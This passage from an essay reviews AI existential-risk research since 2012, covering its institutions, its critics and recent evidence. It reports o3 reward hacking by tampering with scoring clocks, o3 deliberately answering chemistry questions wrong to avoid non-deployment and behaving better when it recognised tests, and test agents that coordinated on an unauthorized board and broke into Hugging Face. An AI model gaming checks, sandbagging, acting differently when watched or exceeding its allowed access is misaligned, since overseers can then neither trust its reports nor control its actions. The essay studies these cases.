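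A slowdown is worth most if research is going well but slowly. In the original example, a 50% chance that the answer comes too late halves the value of perfect research, from 0.4 units to 0.2. A pause long enough to guarantee an answer in time would restore the lost 0.2 units, so it would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. If the research is getting nowhere, a pause adds nothing to the research's value, though it might still postpone the danger.

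Three days after Amodei's essay, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Such a delay gives a company's researchers more time to examine the model, but it cannot stop a competitor from releasing a more dangerous one. President Trump said more bluntly in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promised never to "stifle" AI. Delay does have real drawbacks, including medicines that arrive later and the possibility that a rival country will not wait. Neither man argued, as Ng had in 2015, that the problem was too remote to work on.

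## What the research has delivered since 2012

In 2012 Price, Rees and Tallinn could only promise that research would help. Researchers have since gained funding, colleagues and, in the last few years, AI systems capable enough to test some of the founders' ideas on. They have confirmed, on a small scale, several claims that sounded far-fetched in 2012. Critics say the field has studied the danger in the wrong way, drawn attention away from more urgent problems, or even helped to create the machines it warned about.

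### New institutions

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) began slowly. Popular Science's 2018 profile *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* reports that Tallinn put in close to $200,000 at the start. The first postdoctoral researchers did not arrive until September 2015, according to CSER's *About us* page.

By then the subject had become more respectable. In January 2015 CSER helped the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had also co-founded, to hold a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. It led to an open letter calling for research to make AI safe and beneficial. The letter said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", but did not mention extinction. Horvitz signed it, six years after he had set up the sceptical AAAI panel. CSER describes the signatories as thousands of research leaders, which overstates their standing, since members of the public could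 sign too. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million that year, about fifty times what Tallinn first spent on CSER. The institute soon awarded about $7 million in grants to 37 research teams.

In 2016 CSER launched a second Cambridge centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, with £10 million over ten years. The University of Oxford closed FHI, the institute that had done most to found the field, on 16 April 2024, after what FHI called "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy. FHI said the faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money since 2020. By that account, a lack of donors was not the reason it closed, and one donor had offered it up to £13.4 million in 2018.

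Governments entered the field in 2023, when Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced systems. Britain renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Governments also backed an International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in 2026. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says in *International AI safety report 2026* that independent experts wrote the report to summarize the scientific evidence for policymakers, and that it makes no specific policy recommendations. This is close to the firmer consensus on which risks were real that Rees hoped for, although experts can agree on a summary of the evidence and still disagree about extinction.

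CSER now works on much besides AI. In 2023 it became part of a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's *People* lists 53 staff across three centres. CSER's director since 2025, S. M. Amadae, is an expert on nuclear security. In May 2026 she and her colleagues launched a free textbook and online course on nuclear weapons, a danger that the founding statement left out. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, she warns that leaders with about 15 minutes to decide on a nuclear strike might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to escalate quickly.

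CSER also published a report in 2026 on how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might misuse advanced AI. In *Експертите од Кембриџ предупредуваат*, the Macedonian service of the Turkish news agency Anadolu reports CSER's view that cybercrime is perhaps the most immediate risk. Such misuse differs from the danger Price and Tallinn feared, which was a machine that nobody controlled.

The University of Cambridge's *Existential risk* credits CSER with prompting governments and AI businesses to act on existential risk, and with changing international norms about publishing AI research. These are the university's own claims, and they are hard to check because governments had other reasons to act, above all the success of ChatGPT from late 2022. CSER may well have had considerable influence on the people who now study AI. But most of the direct evidence on how advanced systems behave has come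 from AI companies and specialist testing groups, which have the necessary access.

### Cheating to reach a goal

Price's automated furniture factory does what its makers told it to do, not what they wanted. Programmers already knew of harmless examples of this problem. In 2013 Tom Murphy built a program that taught itself to play Nintendo games, and when it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game indefinitely.

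*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five colleagues, turned this worry into a research problem. It described an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, and so learns to shut off its vision. In 2011, on the call with Karnofsky and Tallinn, Amodei had doubted that anyone could usefully prepare for the danger. The paper is some evidence that researchers could, because it identified a fault that became a practical nuisance once AI systems improved.

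*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often o3, an advanced AI system from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, cheated on tests. For the paper, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI systems, gave o3 programming and research tasks that a computer program scored, and looked for runs in which o3 raised its score by exploiting the scoring. When the task was to make a program faster, for instance, o3 sometimes tampered with the clock that timed the program.

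| Tasks | Runs | Runs with cheating | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General software tasks | 1,087 | 8 | 0.7% |
| AI research tasks | 128 | 39 | 30.5% |

METR thought the difference was probably mainly because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. The 30.5 per cent therefore measures how often o3 cheated when cheating was easy, and the rate varied greatly from task to task. Some cheating may have escaped notice, which would make both figures too low.

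The most interesting finding was that o3 cheated even though it rejected such tricks when asked about them and could tell that users did not want them. This supports Price and Tallinn's claim that a machine could understand what people want and still do something else, which was the part of their argument that many people found hardest to believe. It also counts against Hossenfelder's hope that making machines really intelligent would be enough.

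A program that rigs a clock is still very far from causing human extinction. It stops once it has a better score, whereas the furniture factory would have to take over the world's resources and defeat everyone who objects. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to stop the cheating. The danger would be greater if training taught systems to hide their cheating, which is hard to rule out when developers can reward only what they see.

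### Behaving better under test

Chalmers recommended testing early machines in simulated worlds, and Karnofsky thought no safety plan would work without tests along the way. Both proposals rely on a machine behaving in a test much as it would elsewhere.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They tested whether training could stop a system from secretly pursuing goals of its own. Since such goals can't be observed directly, they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly in a test. In one scenario, OpenAI's o3 model read in a document that a model would not be deployed if it did too well at chemistry, and it deliberately answered some chemistry questions wrong.

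The researchers trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert action before acting. They then tried the models in 26 kinds of test, with more than 180 settings, that differed greatly from the training. The rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

This result is less impressive because the models noticed the tests. Both write out their reasoning before they act, and they often wrote that somebody was probably testing them. The researchers varied this awareness and found that raising it reduced covert actions, while lowering it increased them. They therefore could not rule out that recognizing the tests accounted for some of the improvement.

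A test could greatly understate how often a system acts covertly if the system can recognize tests. Suppose a system acts covertly in 5 per cent of real situations but in only 0.1 per cent of the tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 95 per cent of tests and behaves as usual in the rest, testers will measure a rate of about 0.35 per cent, roughly one-fourteenth of the real rate. If the system got better at recognizing tests, it would appear safer even if its behaviour in real situations stayed the same.

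The researchers built their scenarios to provoke covert behaviour, so the 13 per cent figure does not measure how often o3 misbehaved for ordinary customers. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model plans to deceive. People drive more carefully when they see a police car, and the models' training data includes many descriptions of tests. The study also depended on reading the models' reasoning in more or less normal English, and the researchers warned that this would become harder if models moved away from it.

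These findings matter for extinction risk indirectly. If people cannot trust the tests, they may not find out that a much more capable system is dangerous until they have started to use it. The findings do not show that o3 had the goal of escaping human control, let alone the ability. Research has exposed the problem while the systems are still weak enough to study. This is the strongest example so far of the kind of help the founders promised, though research has not yet produced a test that a clever system cannot recognize as one.

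### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that developers use to share AI models and data. METR investigated and published its findings on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

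METR judged that the agents were trying to understand how the program that scored their test worked, more than to steal the answers. If so, their motive was much the same as o3's in the earlier study. But o3 interfered with the test it was taking, while these agents attacked an outside company to learn about theirs. They needed no hostility towards Hugging Face to do this, which fits Price's comparison with gorillas.

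The incident answers an objection that nobody could settle in 2012, that programs would stay within whatever limits their makers set. The limits failed in a way that several hundred agents could use at once, and the people in charge were slow to find out. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until the 20th.

But this was one incident in a hacking test, with agents that OpenAI had set to find ways into computer systems, so it cannot be used to estimate how often ordinary AI agents do such things. About 500 of the agents did not take part. METR called its own investigation brief, and inferences about an AI agent's motives from its messages and actions may be wrong. Above all, people regained control. An extinction would require machines that people could not stop, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face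 were far less powerful than that.

After Tallinn's 2012 lecture, Anil Madhavapeddy complained that talk of superior machines distracted from insecure computer systems. The Hugging Face attack combined the two dangers he had contrasted, because agents outside human control got in through weaknesses in ordinary computer security. Work on securing computers would have helped whether Tallinn or Madhavapeddy was right.

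The attack also changed what OpenAI did. In August the company said it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. But an attack on a real company prompted the pause, and earlier laboratory findings that systems would cheat on their tests had not prevented that attack.

### Narrow methods and rich donors

The most searching criticism of the field came from two people inside it. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk since Bostrom's early papers. By this they mean a combination of three beliefs:

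- that humans should develop into something better than human;
- that the best future is the one with the most happiness in total;
- that the distant future matters so much that it should often decide what people do now.

Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories that includes the second belief. They also point out that Bostrom's definition oddly counts a billion years of fair and sustainable human life without major technological progress as an existential catastrophe, just like extinction in a nuclear war.

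They object that researchers usually take one threat at a time, estimate its probability and multiply it by the harm. People who study floods and famines also ask why some societies are so easily hurt and what makes one disaster lead to another. Kemp's own work follows this approach. His research suggests that societies rarely collapse from a single cause, according to the Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong*, an article about a November 2026 conference in Vienna on the end of the world. The sudden fall of the Western Roman Empire in 476, for example, followed centuries of political turmoil, economic trouble and military defeat. Kemp's main worry about AI is that it could worsen mass surveillance and inequality.

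Cremer and Kemp also object to who funds the research. Most of the research centres are in or near Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, and the millionaires and billionaires who fund them often also advise them. They think a field like this carries a "response risk", meaning its recommendations may do more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions, borrow better methods from other fields, and let a much wider range of people judge which risks are worth taking.

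The founders have a good answer to the ethical criticism. Their 2012 case rested on the deaths of people already alive, so someone can accept it while rejecting all three techno-utopian beliefs. Cremer and Kemp themselves call the academic study of extinction "commendable and overdue". Their criticism of Bostrom's definition damages his argument much more than it damages the Cambridge statement.

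It is less clear which method is better. Studying how societies become fragile is clearly useful for understanding most catastrophes, and it could show how AI might contribute to one gradually. But no past collapse involved a takeover by something more intelligent than humans, so the history of collapses may be a poor guide to the danger that Price and Tallinn described. The two approaches would probably find different things, which is a reason to fund both.

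The concern about money is justified. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes a $1 million grant that followed earlier support, which had paid for a five-year post for CSER's director from July 2023. CSER said it could not otherwise have recruited a director of that calibre. Since Tallinn co-founded both organizations, his influence on the subject extends well beyond his own first donation. Cremer also wrote in 2021 that some colleagues had urged her and Kemp not to publish because they feared that criticism would cost the field its funding.

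CSER's use of the money is partly reassuring. Its first director in the post was Matthew Connelly, a historian, and his successor works on nuclear weapons, so Tallinn's fear of AI has evidently not dictated the choice. Kemp has also kept a Cambridge affiliation. A wider public could properly decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits of AI, but it would be no better placed than Apollo Research to find out whether a system behaves differently when tested.

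### Whether the warnings created the danger

The field's part in founding the companies that now build advanced AI may be an example of Cremer and Kemp's response risk. Through the field's warnings, ambitious people heard that AGI was possible and would be the most powerful technology ever made, and met rich donors who agreed, which could have helped the companies get started.

OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote in 2023 that Singularity Institute founder Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know why OpenAI was started.

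Tallinn's investments make the charge more personal. He was an early investor in DeepMind and sat on its board. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first large investment round, which raised $124 million and valued the company at about $461 million. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not expect to make money from it, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. He saw it as support for a company that put safety first. Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising more than $100 billion at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Forbes then put Tallinn's wealth at over $20 billion.

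Tallinn himself told the news site Semafor in 2023 that it was great to have a company focused on safety, but that "this is proliferation" and he was not sure anyone should be doing such work. In October 2025, while he owned part of a leading AI company, he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

Whether Tallinn's money made the world more dangerous depends on what would have happened without it. Google researchers invented the transformer for reasons unrelated to extinction, chips kept improving, and large companies had strong commercial reasons to build on both. Some other company would very likely have reached the same point, though perhaps later. Tallinn's defenders can argue that a careful company at the front of the field will find more of the dangers and set a better example. But Anthropic competes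 closely with OpenAI, and that race may push both companies to hurry.

Safety research can also both make AI safer and speed up its development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, without writing down what a backflip was, by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. This was progress on getting machines to do what people want. The method later helped to turn language models into products such as ChatGPT, which set off the present AI race.

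The charge is weaker against CSER than against its co-founder. DeepMind began in 2010, two years before the Cambridge proposal, and Altman credited Yudkowsky. CSER did help with the Puerto Rico conference, after which Musk funded research and, that December, co-founded OpenAI. This makes it plausible that CSER had some influence, but doesn't show how much.

Companies may also find the warnings useful as publicity, since saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. People at the Vienna conference discussed this concern. Anthropic's share prospectus warned that sufficiently advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks if developers lacked proper safeguards, and this evidently did not deter investors. The warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe, because companies list dangers in such documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

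### Distraction from present harms

Others object that talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. Terah Lyons, then director of the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and campaigners together, told Popular Science that people risked building a world they did not want to live in if they ignored problems such as biased algorithms. She added that some of these problems were early versions of ones superintelligent machines might raise.

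Tallinn made remarks that the critics could easily use. When another guest at a Cambridge dinner brought up the news, he answered, "I am not interested in near-term risks". He described CSER's work on climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons as "gateway drugs" that would lead people to worry about AI. His colleagues who worked on those subjects may have disagreed that this was the purpose of their work.

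Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the objection in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about AI as a possible catastrophe, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. Participants then said how much various dangers worried them.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their worry about present harms. They remained much more concerned about present harms, whichever headlines they had read. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the charge, which assumes that people have a fixed amount of worry and that a more dramatic story diverts it from present harms.

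The experiment is weaker evidence about governments and donors, because they have fixed budgets. An official who worries about both biased algorithms and extinction may still have only one team to assign. The experiment also used only a few headlines, so it cannot show what effect years of coverage might have.

The UK AI Security Institute is a better place to look for that effect, because it dates from a period when ministers were talking about extinction. Yet its *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes work on fraud, impersonation and cybercrime, which already hurt people. But when the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the work would concentrate on serious security risks, and bias in algorithms, the problem Lyons had raised, was no longer a priority. Official attention did shift away from some present harms, but towards crime and national security.
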